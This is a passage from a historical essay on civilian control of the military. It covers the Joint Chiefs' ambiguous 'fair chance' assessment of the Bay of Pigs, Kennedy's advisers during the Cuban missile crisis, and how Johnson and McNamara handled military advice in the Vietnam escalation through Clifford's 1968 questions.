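In "Rumsfeld's War", an afterword to the 2003 paperback, Cohen wrote that the planning had followed the model of the unequal dialogue and had produced "a swift and relatively cheap victory on the battlefield". He also noted that American forces had seemed unprepared for the collapse of order afterward. By 2005 he was far more critical, telling the *Washington Post* that he had never imagined the high command, civilian and military, would treat the occupation as less important than the invasion. He also had not expected the two leaders of the early occupation, whom he thought unsuited to their tasks, to serve their full terms.

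In *Foreign Affairs* in 2007, the political scientist Michael Desch blamed the situation in Iraq on "willful disregard for military advice". He called for a return to the "old division of labor", in which civilians give officers "due deference" on tactics and operations. Feaver puts Desch and Huntington among the "professional supremacists", who chiefly fear civilian meddling in war, and counts Cohen, Kohn and himself as "civilian supremacists", who chiefly fear weak civilian direction. In *Salute and Disobey?* (Myers, Kohn and colleagues, 2007), Kohn and Richard Myers, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs under Rumsfeld, replied that Desch's article contained important errors of fact and interpretation.

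Desch's case is strongest on the size of the invasion force. Rumsfeld had pressed for a small force, and some critics had warned that it would be too small to secure the country after the battle. The case is weaker on the period after the invasion. Connelly argues that civilian and military leaders had long agreed that the military should not take the lead in nation-building, and that between 2004 and 2006 Bush, Rumsfeld and the commanders in Iraq largely agreed on keeping the American presence small. Since the officers already supported this policy, deferring to them more would not have changed it.

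Rumsfeld examined the size and speed of the invasion force in detail, but he apparently pressed Franks much less hard on who would govern and police Iraq after the invasion succeeded. By Cohen's own standard, that was a failure to probe. Cohen reached his 2003 verdict too early, because he based it only on the battle.

The anger that Rumsfeld caused is poor evidence for or against questioning operational decisions, because the leaders Cohen admires enraged their generals too. Government Executive's *Stakes high in battle between Rumsfeld, generals* (2006) described officers' resentment of the dismissive attitude of Rumsfeld's team, and reported that at least three active-duty generals had declined the post of army chief of staff. It would be more useful to know how often an officer's objection changed Rumsfeld's mind.

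### Telling a question from interference

Churchill asked about VICTOR because he had to make a decision about the tanks. He asked for assumptions and figures, which Brooke's staff could supply, and he did not tell Brooke how to defend Norfolk. Brooke could also have won the argument with better figures. At Latrun, by contrast, Ben-Gurion decided what to do himself and sent a brigade to do it.

Leaders sometimes have to do more than ask questions because the matter is political. Even then, they can often set a limit instead of choosing the method. Churchill's cap on French civilian deaths worked much like the ceiling in the economists' example. A leader can also ask officers to work out an option the officers dislike. Feaver and Kohn defend this as part of the civilian's right to be wrong, if only because the leader may learn from the work how difficult the option would be.

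Whether a civilian should question an operational decision depends partly on the civilian's role. Feaver and Kohn explain that American civilians outside the chain of command may not give the military orders, but may request information if the president or the secretary of defense has assigned them to oversee military affairs. A general who gets a call from a White House aide may not know whether the aide is curious or is passing on the president's wishes, so the aide should say which.

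The hardest cases arise when a secretary of defense keeps asking the same question. Suppose a secretary asks whether a general could manage with fewer troops, and the general says no, with good reasons. The secretary may accept the answer, or overrule the general and take responsibility for the risk. But if the secretary keeps asking until the general lowers the number, the secretary has in effect chosen the size of the force, while the record shows it as the general's recommendation.

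## What did Kennedy change between the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis?

A military recommendation can also stay on the record after civilians have changed the plan it assessed. This happened in President John F. Kennedy's first months in office. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles armed and trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs to begin overthrowing Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them in three days and captured nearly all of them. According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), Kennedy complained to an aide that the Joint Chiefs "had just sat there nodding, saying it ..." But ten weeks before the landing, they had sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a written evaluation that included several of the reasons the invasion failed.

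### What the chiefs wrote

The evaluation of 3 February 1961, in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, has seventeen lettered conclusions. Those about the landing are mostly favorable. The chiefs thought the beachhead was the best in Cuba for the purpose. They also thought that the air attacks should succeed if they achieved surprise and the CIA was right about Castro's air defenses, and that the exiles should be able to hold off the first counterattacks.

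The conclusions about what would happen next were much more pessimistic. Without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army "could eventually reduce the beachhead." Supply arrangements were "marginal at best" and would be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. Even so, the chiefs concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success."

The annexes gave further reasons for concern. Only 18 of the brigade's 826 ground troops had supply jobs. The companies that were to land from the sea had never practiced a landing and had no practice scheduled. The air strikes could fail if the Cubans had jets and pilots, which in April they did. The chiefs' staff knew about the brigade only from a briefing three days earlier. The chiefs therefore warned that their view of the exiles' fighting quality rested on "second and third hand reports" and asked for a team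 of officers to make an independent inspection.

An annex also shows that the chiefs judged the exiles' three tasks separately. The exiles had to land, hold a beachhead long enough to set up a government and inspire uprisings, and join the guerrillas in the mountains if they lost the beachhead. The chiefs thought the force should manage the landing and, if necessary, the retreat. They gave holding the beachhead a "fair chance" because it depended more on popular support than on military factors. So the officers' best-known judgment about the Bay of Pigs was largely a guess about Cuban politics, on which they had no special expertise.

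### Where the 30 percent came from

Many later accounts report that "fair" meant about 30 percent. The figure comes from Brigadier General David Gray, who led the officers who drafted the evaluation. Friedman traces it to an interview Gray gave to the historian Peter Wyden, who published it in 1979. Gray said his group had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good." He was still troubled in 1977, sixteen years after the event, that he had not insisted on figures, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

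Friedman and colleagues write that the chiefs had agreed on the 30 percent among themselves, but Poole (2011) gives a different account in the official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1961-1964*. Lieutenant General Earle Wheeler, who directed the chiefs' staff, wanted an overall verdict and suggested the word "fair." When Wheeler pressed for more, Gray worked out odds of thirty in favor and seventy against. Wheeler then told the chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, that the plan was "basically sound," without mentioning the odds. On this account, the chiefs may never have seen the number.

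Readers of the evaluation understood "fair chance" in different ways. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, later said the plan "should have accomplished the mission." McNamara recalled in May 1961 that he had known the chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work but had believed it was the best opportunity the country would get. Poole doubts that McNamara had understood how poor the odds were. The CIA quoted the phrase in papers that argued for the invasion. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that when a forecasting company recently asked workshop participants what "fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60.

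The chiefs were probably vague more out of etiquette than because their aims differed from Kennedy's. Bates and Rosenbloom (1998) argue in the Harvard teaching case *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* that the chiefs regarded the plan as the CIA's and thought it impertinent to volunteer opinions on it. They also report that Gray's committee took a more pessimistic view than the one in the paper the chiefs signed.

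Kennedy did not get a numerical estimate until 16 March, when he asked Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, how likely the operation was to succeed. Burke put it at about 50 percent, but by then they were discussing a different plan.

### How the plan changed after the evaluation

The February evaluation assessed a landing near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast beside the Escambray Mountains. On 11 March Kennedy rejected this plan because it would make the American role too obvious. The CIA produced alternatives within days, and on 15 March the chiefs approved their staff's assessment of them after a twenty-minute briefing. The chiefs ranked the Bay of Pigs first among the new plans but wrote that none was as likely to succeed as the original. Poole reports that McNamara misread this as a preference for the Bay of Pigs.

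One of the plans the chiefs ranked lower was a night landing at Trinidad, their preferred site, without air strikes or parachute troops. A month before the invasion, they wrote that it had a "small chance of ultimate success," partly because it lacked air support.

Moving the landing from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs also removed the brigade's escape route. From Trinidad a beaten brigade could have retreated into the mountains, but the Bay of Pigs lay among swamps, eighty miles from them. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. But according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy asked on 29 March whether the men could still become guerrillas, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, replied that failure would mean withdrawing the whole force. If so, Kennedy and his senior officials did not take in the answer. The official inquiry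 later found that they had been counting on the guerrilla option. On the third day of the battle even Lemnitzer told the president that it was time for the brigade to "go guerrilla," and was surprised when Bissell said the men were not prepared for it.

The inspection the chiefs had requested took place in late February. The inspection team's air force member put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15 and warned that a single Cuban plane could sink some or all of the invasion fleet. The chiefs told McNamara that the team's evaluations were generally valid and repeated that the initial assault should succeed.

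On 15 April eight of the exiles' bombers attacked Cuban airfields, but photographs showed only five aircraft definitely destroyed. The next day Kennedy called off the strikes planned for dawn on the day of the landing, on the advice of Secretary of State Dean Rusk. Bissell and the CIA's deputy director objected but declined Rusk's offer to let them appeal to the president. Nobody consulted the chiefs. Castro's remaining planes sank the ship that carried the brigade's reserve ammunition and drove another aground.

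Better air support might not have saved the brigade. Rearden (2012), in *Council of War*, another official history, considers the landing probably doomed from the start because the exiles were poorly trained and equipped and faced a much larger army. But Kennedy had relied on the chiefs' favorable verdict while removing its conditions, and the chiefs did not tell him plainly that the verdict no longer held. Before a meeting with Kennedy on 4 April, Lemnitzer argued vigorously against the Bay of Pigs with an assistant secretary of state, who told him the president had already chosen it. Lemnitzer did not raise the matter at the meeting.

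### The inquiry and the memorandum

Kennedy publicly took the blame and privately asked General Maxwell Taylor, a retired head of the army, to find out what had gone wrong. The other three members of Taylor's panel were Burke, Attorney General Robert Kennedy and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Burke and Dulles had a stake in the answer. The panel heard about fifty witnesses. Lemnitzer testified that the chiefs had only appraised the plan and that approving it was not their job. Burke, who also testified, said that the chiefs had done their duty under the procedures in force, "but morally, they did not." He regretted having accepted briefings instead of demanding a written plan he could examine closely.

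The final report of 13 June found that the chiefs had not opposed the Bay of Pigs plan and that their acquiescence had given others "the impression of approval." A draft had gone further, referring to "de facto approval" and to the twenty-minute briefing. Lemnitzer protested that he had spent hours on the plans and that a good briefing can cover a great deal in twenty minutes. The final version dropped both references.

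On 26 June Kennedy made Taylor his Military Representative, a new White House post advising him on military matters and watching over the intelligence agencies. Two days later he signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 55* (1961), which closely paraphrased a recommendation from Taylor's panel. In it he made the chiefs responsible for offering advice on their own initiative as well as on request. He told them to bring it to him "direct and unfiltered" and to present the military factor "without reserve or hesitation." He also gave them a responsibility in the Cold War, including paramilitary operations, similar to the one they had in conventional war. He regarded them as "more than military men" and expected them to help fit military needs into the wider context.

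Kennedy also had doubts about the CIA. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2026) show that he considered dismantling the agency and had an aide, Arthur Schlesinger, study how the British organized their intelligence services.

Under Memorandum 55, the chiefs could no longer excuse their silence by saying that another agency owned the plan. But the memorandum did not require anyone to show them a plan again after changing it, or require them to state odds. Its request for wider advice could also lead officers to mix politics into their advice more often, which might make political guesses in military papers, such as the "fair chance," harder to spot.

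Kennedy also replaced most of the chiefs. By October 1962, Shoup was the only one from April 1961 still in his post. Taylor had become chairman, and Wheeler, who had suggested the word "fair," headed the army. General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the nuclear bomber force, headed the air force, and Admiral George Anderson headed the navy.

These changes did not restore trust. At a meeting in May 1961, Kennedy lectured the chiefs on their duty to advise him, and they responded with "icy silence," according to Rearden. That same month he asked each of them what to do about Laos, where communist forces were gaining ground, and got separate measures that did not add up to a plan. He relied on diplomacy instead. He later said that without the Bay of Pigs the United States would have been fighting in Laos, "and that would be a hundred times worse."

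### Forty-five minutes with the chiefs

In mid-October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy spent three days discussing them with a small group of advisers that included Taylor. On the morning of 19 October he met all the chiefs for forty-five minutes and taped the meeting. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes a transcript.

The chiefs had settled their position an hour earlier. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, they wanted a surprise air attack on a wide range of military targets, followed by surveillance and a complete blockade. The heads of the army, navy and air force also favored an invasion, while Taylor wanted only to prepare for one. (The typed notes say "Trade Cuba?", which is probably a misreading of "Invade Cuba?")

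Kennedy began with the political problem as he saw it. A U.S. attack on Cuba would give the Soviet Union an excuse to take West Berlin, which the Western allies could not defend with conventional forces. The Europeans would blame "the trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin." His only alternative would then be to fire nuclear weapons, "which is a hell of an alternative." A blockade of Cuba was dangerous too, because the Soviets might respond by blockading Berlin.

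LeMay replied that the only choice was direct military action. A blockade, he said, would give the Soviets time to hide the missiles in the woods and would lead "right into war." He called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938. Kennedy asked how the Soviets would retaliate for an attack. LeMay did not expect them to, as long as the United States made clear that it would fight for Berlin. Kennedy objected that the Soviets could not let the Americans destroy their missiles, "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything." LeMay answered that they had backed down before when the United States took a strong stand, citing Lebanon, where US marines had landed unopposed in 1958.

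Lebanon was a weak precedent because the marines there had not bombed any Soviet troops. Taylor conceded that the Soviets would do something to save face, but he expected a much smaller response than a move on Berlin. LeMay was also wrong that the mobile missiles could be moved into dense woods. Naftali and Zelikow note that the missiles and their equipment were far too large for this, which American officials understood only some days later.

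LeMay knew much more than Kennedy about bombing, but they disagreed mainly about how the Soviet government would react, and Kennedy had talked with its foreign minister the night before. Kennedy also asked the officers about matters on which they were the experts. They told him they could strike on Sunday but preferred Tuesday, and that an invasion could begin seven days after the strike. When he asked how effective the strike would be, LeMay said, "I think we can guarantee hitting them." Taylor had already warned that they could never be sure of getting all the missiles.

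Shoup asked why the missiles in Cuba were intolerable when the Soviet Union had long aimed far more at the United States from its own territory. Kennedy picked up the point, saying that the missiles added to the danger but did not create it. Shoup was not arguing for leaving them alone, though. After Kennedy left, the recorder captured Shoup complaining to LeMay that the government always did things piecemeal.

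The meeting may have influenced Kennedy more than the chiefs realized. Just afterward he asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, to keep the air strike option open. Naftali and Zelikow think he had become less sure of the blockade, perhaps because of the chiefs' arguments or because Bundy, too, had decided overnight that he favored a strike. On 22 October Kennedy announced a blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

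Nobody at the meeting knew how many nuclear weapons were already on the island. Rearden writes that warheads for the medium-range missiles began arriving in early October and that American intelligence failed to detect them. He calls the evidence for short-range nuclear weapons sketchy. But General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, told a 1992 conference in Havana that his country had sent such weapons, and Soviet documents released since then support him. Soviet forces could therefore have used nuclear weapons against troops landing in the invasion that three of the chiefs favored. In the audible parts of the recording, neither Kennedy nor the officers raised this possibility.

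### Did distrust prevent a war?

Kennedy's admirers can argue that the Bay of Pigs taught him to distrust confident officers, and that this saved him from a disastrous attack eighteen months later. The outcome gives them some support, since LeMay and Anderson both predicted that a blockade would lead to fighting on worse terms, and it did not. Their prediction that the Soviets would accept an air strike was never tested. But one peaceful outcome doesn't show that the blockade was safe, or that a strike would have led to war.

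Distrust of the military also explains only part of the decision. Four civilians, Bundy, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, CIA director John McCone and former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, favored an air strike on 19 October. Kennedy therefore had to choose between two groups of civilians, one of which agreed with the chiefs. His own objections were about Berlin and the allies, and he could have raised them even if he had trusted the chiefs completely. Questioning the advice himself, hearing opposing cases and taking several days to decide probably helped him most. He had asked questions in April 1961 too, but he later told his military aide that he had not known enough to ask the right ones.

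The less flattering reading is that distrust pushed the chiefs out of the discussion and made their later advice worse. On 19 October, Taylor told the service chiefs that the president was leaning toward a blockade, and they then had less than an hour to change his mind. Rearden writes that some of them did not trust Taylor to report their views accurately, and that his poor hearing may have made this worse. Poole writes that they tended to see him as the civilians' representative among the chiefs. In the recorded meeting, though, Taylor stated their common position clearly and then let each of them speak, so Kennedy heard their argument even though it did not persuade him.

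The evidence of lasting damage is stronger. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy thought the chiefs had failed to speak up, while the chiefs thought civilians had ruined the plan by changing it at the last minute. The chiefs feared the same thing would happen over Berlin and in the missile crisis. Neither the inquiry nor Memorandum 55 settled this disagreement. Poole concludes that Taylor's appointment as chairman, a post he kept under Lyndon Johnson until 1964, improved relations only for a time, because the improvement depended on him personally.

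In 1963 Taylor persuaded the chiefs to endorse a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. LeMay told senators that the treaty was "a net disadvantage" on military and technical grounds alone, but that he supported it for political reasons, which he said the chiefs had a duty to weigh. Kennedy had asked for this kind of advice in Memorandum 55. But Poole finds that the chiefs' joint written statement did not clearly show a military disadvantage, so a senator who read only the statement could have missed it.

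## Who deferred to whom in the Vietnam escalation?

Taylor was still chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and McNamara still secretary of defense, when Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Johnson also inherited a war in which South Vietnam's anticommunist government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, guerrillas backed by communist North Vietnam. The United States had sent 16,000 military advisers to help the South, as Stevenson notes in a chapter on how Johnson managed the war.

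By the end of July 1965, Johnson had committed the United States to a large ground war. Some critics say he ignored his generals, and others say they drew him in step by step. Each account fits some of his decisions.

### Win or get out

The chiefs thought half measures would fail. On 22 January 1964 they urged McNamara to drop many of the limits on American action, bomb North Vietnam and possibly send combat troops, according to an official study by Poole and Andrade in *Chairmen in Crisis* (2013). In February General Wallace Greene, the new head of the Marine Corps, told the other chiefs that the government had to decide "either to pull out of South Vietnam or to stay there and win," and he favored staying.

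On 4 March the chiefs met the president. According to notes published in *The Greene Papers* (Greene, 2015), Taylor recommended attacking selected targets in the North, including Hanoi, and predicted that the communist response would not grow stronger. Greene disagreed with that prediction and told Johnson that expanding the war would bring a major campaign like the one in Korea, though perhaps smaller, with some risk of a world war. The president had to decide whether South Vietnam was the place to take that risk.

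Johnson said he found Greene's analysis more convincing than Taylor's. But a war might cost the Democrats the election in November, and he would rather stay out of one until December. Taylor and McNamara were about to leave for Saigon, the South's capital. Greene concluded that Johnson was indirectly telling Taylor not to come back recommending an expansion of the war.

McNamara returned with a plan for more aid to South Vietnam and no open attacks on the North. The chiefs wrote to him that they did not believe this program could reverse the course of the war without early action against Hanoi. In a milder note to the president, Taylor wrote that the chiefs found the program acceptable but that it might not be enough.

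The chiefs also weakened their case by disagreeing. That spring Greene and General LeMay of the air force wanted to expand operations at once, while Taylor, General Wheeler of the army and Admiral David McDonald of the navy saw no reason to change a policy the president had just approved. Because most of the chiefs opposed immediate action, McNamara let the matter drop. In these months the military did most of the deferring, shifting its advice toward what the president wanted.

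### What the war games found

McNamara and other civilians came to favor "graduated pressure," in which the United States would bomb the North lightly, then more heavily, expecting Hanoi to give up the insurgency to avoid the next step. Most of the chiefs thought that bombing should destroy the enemy's ability to fight instead of sending signals. But they too made assumptions about what heavy bombing could achieve.

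The Pentagon's Joint Staff had been exploring such plans since 1962 in a series of war games called SIGMA, in which one team played the American government and another its enemies. The players included LeMay, Wheeler and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that the results hardly varied across scenarios and players. The American team kept trying to bomb the North into submission, the North kept fighting, and the war became long, costly and divisive at home. The team playing the communists in 1962 explained that it had aimed to win, even if that took years, while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing.

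According to the Hoover Institution, one war game predicted the dates on which the bombing would start and marines would land at Da Nang. The accuracy of the dates was partly luck, and no game can establish how a real government in Hanoi would behave. LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and the result did depend on the referees' assumptions about bombing. But those who favored bombing had no better evidence about Hanoi's breaking point.

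The games shook the confidence of John McCone, the CIA's director, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown they were ineffective. Bundy and McNamara dismissed the games, and Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to Johnson.

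On 3 November 1964, while Americans were voting, senior officials began secretly discussing how to save South Vietnam (Logevall, 2004, *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*). Johnson won by a landslide. He was not looking forward to the decision, and he told an aide on tape, "I'm afraid of Vietnam" (Los Angeles Times, *Tapes Reveal LBJ's Vietnam Anxiety as Own Term Begins*).

Wheeler had by then replaced Taylor as chairman. After presenting the chiefs' views at the White House on 1 December, he wryly told the chiefs that no one had objected to their paper "except to the course of action recommended." In February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American air base at Pleiku while Bundy was visiting the country. Bundy drew up a program of graduated pressure, and his paper did more than any of the chiefs' papers to bring about Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that began in March. On 8 March a brigade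 of about 3,500 marines landed to guard the air base at Da Nang.

### From 75,000 troops to 175,000

Later that month the chiefs formally recommended sending American troops to fight. Their memorandum, published by the State Department, cites a marked decline in the military situation over the previous four to six months. Wheeler told Johnson that he needed three divisions, which McNamara calculated would bring the total in Vietnam to 150,000 men.

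Johnson answered with a parable about a businessman who asks "Mr. McNamara's bank" for $150,000 to keep his firm alive and is offered $5,000. The businessman must either take it and do his best or let the firm go under. The historian H. R. McMaster, then an army major, told reporters this story in an interview published in Air & Space Forces Magazine as *Dereliction of Duty* (1998). Johnson then asked Greene's opinion, and Greene said 5,000 marines would do a lot of good. According to McMaster, Greene thought the war might take 700,000 troops, and even the three divisions were only about a quarter of what the chiefs expected to need eventually.

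In June General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, reported that the South's army was close to collapse and asked for a much larger force. His request soon grew to 44 battalions, 34 of them American. Prados, a historian of the war, writes that when Wheeler's office asked whether this would be enough, Westmoreland said no and could not predict the final number.

Johnson had trouble even following the units the military used to count troops. In a call on 10 June, transcribed in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*, he complained that companies, battalions and brigades meant nothing to him because their sizes varied so much, and he wanted to know the number of men. McNamara converted the units for him, and he also interpreted much of the other information that came from the military.

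McNamara then adopted Westmoreland's request. His memorandum of 20 July offered three choices: withdraw, hold at about 75,000 troops while the position weakened, or expand. He recommended expanding to about 175,000 that year. Another 100,000 might have to follow in early 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*. He also wanted to call up 235,000 reservists.

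On 21 July Johnson put this plan to his advisers in two meetings. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, taken by a White House aide, show that he asked what had changed to make the decision necessary and whether other countries had sent all the soldiers they could. He also asked why Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, wouldn't do the same if the United States put in 100,000 more men. Wheeler replied that larger enemy units would be easier to "cream." He put the chance of more northern troops arriving at 50–50, and thought Ho would be foolhardy to send as much as a quarter of his army south.

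Ball asked what would happen if the Viet Cong avoided large battles, as they had against the French. Wheeler said that if the Americans kept harassing them, "they will have to fight somewhere." McNamara admitted that nobody knew what tactics the enemy would use against 175,000 Americans. Westmoreland planned to wear the enemy down in battle, so the whole ground strategy depended on whether the Viet Cong would fight large battles, but the discussion moved on.

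In the afternoon Ball made his case against the plan. He said that the United States could not win, and used a chart from the Korean War to show how public support had fallen as casualties rose. He proposed making demands that the South Vietnamese government could not accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that the communists would then take over. Johnson asked whether breaking the word of three presidents would destroy American credibility. Ball answered that it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to fail to defeat guerrillas. Bundy agreed with much of Ball's argument but saw no evidence that justified such a radical change. Nobody at the table except Ball supported withdrawal.

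This debate may have come too late to matter. McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, had cabled him on 17 July that the president had approved the 34 American battalions, according to a chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. Early in July Bundy had advised Johnson to listen to Ball and then reject his proposal. Before the president arrived at the 21 July meeting, Rusk suggested that civilians testify to Congress to dispel the feeling that the military was making the decisions.

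Johnson did drop one part of the plan, the reserve call-up. The chiefs had assumed that a big war would mean calling up the reserves, and Vance had reported that Johnson would try to push the call-up through. But on 27 July Johnson told Senator Mike Mansfield that he was taking "the soft line" and would not do it, though many in his cabinet wanted to "go all the way." On 28 July he announced that he was raising the force from 75,000 to 125,000, and said only that he would send more later as needed.

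A month later, on 27 August, the chiefs sent McNamara their concept for winning the war, according to the date on the copy published by the State Department.

### Did the chiefs keep quiet?

McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) blames both civilian and military leaders. In his account, Johnson wanted the chiefs to approve decisions he had already made and lend them credibility, but he did not want their advice. McNamara supplied a strategy that suited the president's domestic goals of winning the 1964 election and passing social legislation in 1965. The chiefs thought the strategy would fail but went along with it, hoping that once the bombers and marines were in Vietnam, the president would have to let them fight the war their own way. When Westmoreland complained in the spring of 1965 about troop numbers and controls on the bombing, Wheeler told him they could get more over time.

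Loyalty to their own services also divided the chiefs. McDonald attacked graduated pressure in their private meetings but said nothing about it in front of the president. He later explained that the other chiefs had voted to give an air force general the Pacific command, which admirals had always held, and that McNamara had backed him against them. After that, he "always felt indebted to McNamara." He thought that perhaps the chiefs should have objected forcefully, and he was "sort of ashamed" of his part.

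The way Johnson took advice made it easier to stay silent. From February 1964 he settled much of his national security policy at Tuesday lunches with McNamara, Rusk and Bundy. Wheeler did not become a regular guest until late 1967.

But the chiefs spoke up more than the title of McMaster's last chapter, "Five Silent Men," suggests. Greene had warned Johnson in March 1964 of another Korea. On 26 July 1965, two days before the announcement, Johnson told Senator Richard Russell that the chiefs had spoken fully, "for hours at a time," and that some of them "just scare you." He gave Greene's estimate of 500,000 men as an example (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 26 July 1965*). Johnson had reason to tell a powerful senator that he was consulting his officers, but he must have heard the estimate to repeat it, and he treated this realistic forecast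 as a sign of irresponsibility.

McMaster's argument about Congress is stronger. In July 1965 the House Armed Services Committee asked the chiefs directly whether the war would require mobilization. General Harold Johnson, the head of the army, answered evasively, although he had already ordered preparations for it. *Dereliction of Duty Reconsidered*, a review of McMaster's book from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls him naive about high politics and doubts that the chiefs should have openly defied the president. That is a fair objection to officers campaigning against a policy, but it is a weaker defense of Johnson's evading a question from the legislators who had to fund the war.

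Franker advice might also have led to a larger war. McMaster thinks an honest debate would have exposed the effort as futile, because the chiefs wanted more force than Johnson would allow. But Greene and LeMay would have used that debate to argue for immediate heavy bombing, and the SIGMA war games gave little reason to expect such bombing to work.

In *Masters of War* (1996), the historian Robert Buzzanco judges the officers more harshly. He argues that many of them understood how badly the war might go, and kept asking for measures they knew Johnson would refuse so that the blame would fall on him. One of his examples is Greene, who said publicly in late 1963 that the marines did not want to get more deeply involved. Greene is a poor example, because his private papers, which remained classified until 2011, show that he was a committed hawk in meetings with the chiefs and the president,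 as their editor points out. Buzzanco's argument may fit other officers better, but it depends on their motives, and a general who asks for more than he expects to get may just be bargaining.

Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon's secret history of the war, and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that the system for advising presidents had worked. In their account, presidents received accurate warnings but continued the war because they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse than a long war with poor odds. At each stage they did about as much as they thought necessary to avoid defeat. Much of the evidence from 1965 fits this account. Ball told Johnson in a memorandum on 1 July that nobody could assure him of victory, however many hundred thousand troops he sent. John McNaughton, a senior aide to McNamara who helped plan the escalation, thought sending troops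 and losing would be better than not trying, because it would show that America kept its commitments.

If Gelb and Betts are right, neither more deference nor more questioning would have changed the decision to fight unless it also changed the president's view of the consequences of defeat, a political judgment that Johnson was entitled to make. They explain less well why the war was fought as it was. Given an estimate of five years and 500,000 men, the president and the chiefs should have considered whether the public would support such a war and whether the enemy could outlast it. Ball raised these questions, but neither the president nor the chiefs worked out an answer before the troops sailed.

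As Eliot Cohen complains, civilians chose bombing targets but left the ground strategy alone. Westmoreland's strategy was attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them, and McNamara may not have thought it was his place to question it. According to *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, a study of his part in the 1965 decisions, he believed that strategy should come from the State Department and the White House, and that his own job was to carry it out cheaply and under firm civilian control. But the White House took its military plan from McNamara, who had taken the plan's main figures from Westmoreland.

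Civilians therefore deferred most on the question where the officers' judgment most needed checking. They overrode the chiefs on bombing, where they could point to the risk of war with China and had some support from the war games. They kept the force below what the chiefs thought necessary, but did not ask for a strategy that could succeed with fewer troops. A ceiling like the one in the economists' models works less well when the job may be impossible below it and the commander keeps asking for it to be raised.

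### Clifford's questions

By early 1968 about half a million American troops were in Vietnam. On 31 January the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese attacked cities and bases across the South in the Tet offensive. They lost heavily, but the scale of the attack stunned an American public that had been hearing of steady progress. On 9 February McNamara, who was about to leave office, asked the chiefs for plans to reinforce Westmoreland.

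Johnson considered sending Vance to Saigon to look into the matter, according to a list of questions by Ginsburgh (1968), an air force general on the White House staff. Wheeler went instead. He had been encouraging Westmoreland to ask for more men, and he came back with a request for about 206,000. Roughly half would go to Vietnam soon, and the rest would rebuild the forces available for other emergencies unless Westmoreland needed them too. McMaster says this was the first time Wheeler had asked for the number he thought necessary. Buzzanco thinks Wheeler and Westmoreland expected a refusal that would make Johnson responsible for the outcome.

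The president gave the request to Clark Clifford, a Washington lawyer and old friend who was replacing McNamara. Clifford had warned Johnson in a 1965 letter that Vietnam "could be a quagmire," but he had supported the war since. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he said he still believed in the policy when he entered the Pentagon. His task force included Taylor, CIA director Richard Helms and Paul Warnke, the head of the Pentagon's politico-military office. It was assigned to work out how to find the troops and how sending them would affect the country, but Clifford soon began asking whether to send them at all.

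He spent three full days with the chiefs in their secure conference room. In an article in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969, he set out what he had asked and what he had learned:

- Would 206,000 more men be enough? Nobody could assure him of it, or tell him how many more the war might take.
- Could the enemy match the increase? He could, and probably would.
- What would it require at home? The government would have to call up about 280,000 reservists, draft more men and lengthen tours of duty. It would cost about $2 billion in the next four months and $10 to $12 billion in the following year.
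- Could bombing end the war? Not by itself, and more of it would do little to reduce American casualties.
- When could the South Vietnamese take over the fighting? They were improving, but nobody knew when they would be ready.

Clifford then asked for the plan for victory. The officers told him there was none in the traditional sense, because the president had forbidden them to invade the North, mine its main port or pursue the enemy into Laos and Cambodia. They would go on inflicting losses until the enemy decided to stop fighting. Clifford asked whether that would take six months, a year or two years. The officers disagreed, and he found nobody confident of his own guess.

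The officers had a reasonable complaint about the president's restrictions, but after three years of fighting under them, they still had no estimate of when attrition would succeed. They could not easily have made one, because the government did not agree on the enemy's strength. In April the CIA was preparing to estimate it at between 480,000 and 615,000, including political organizers, about twice the previously agreed figures. The agency based this on essentially the same evidence as before, according to *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* (1968).

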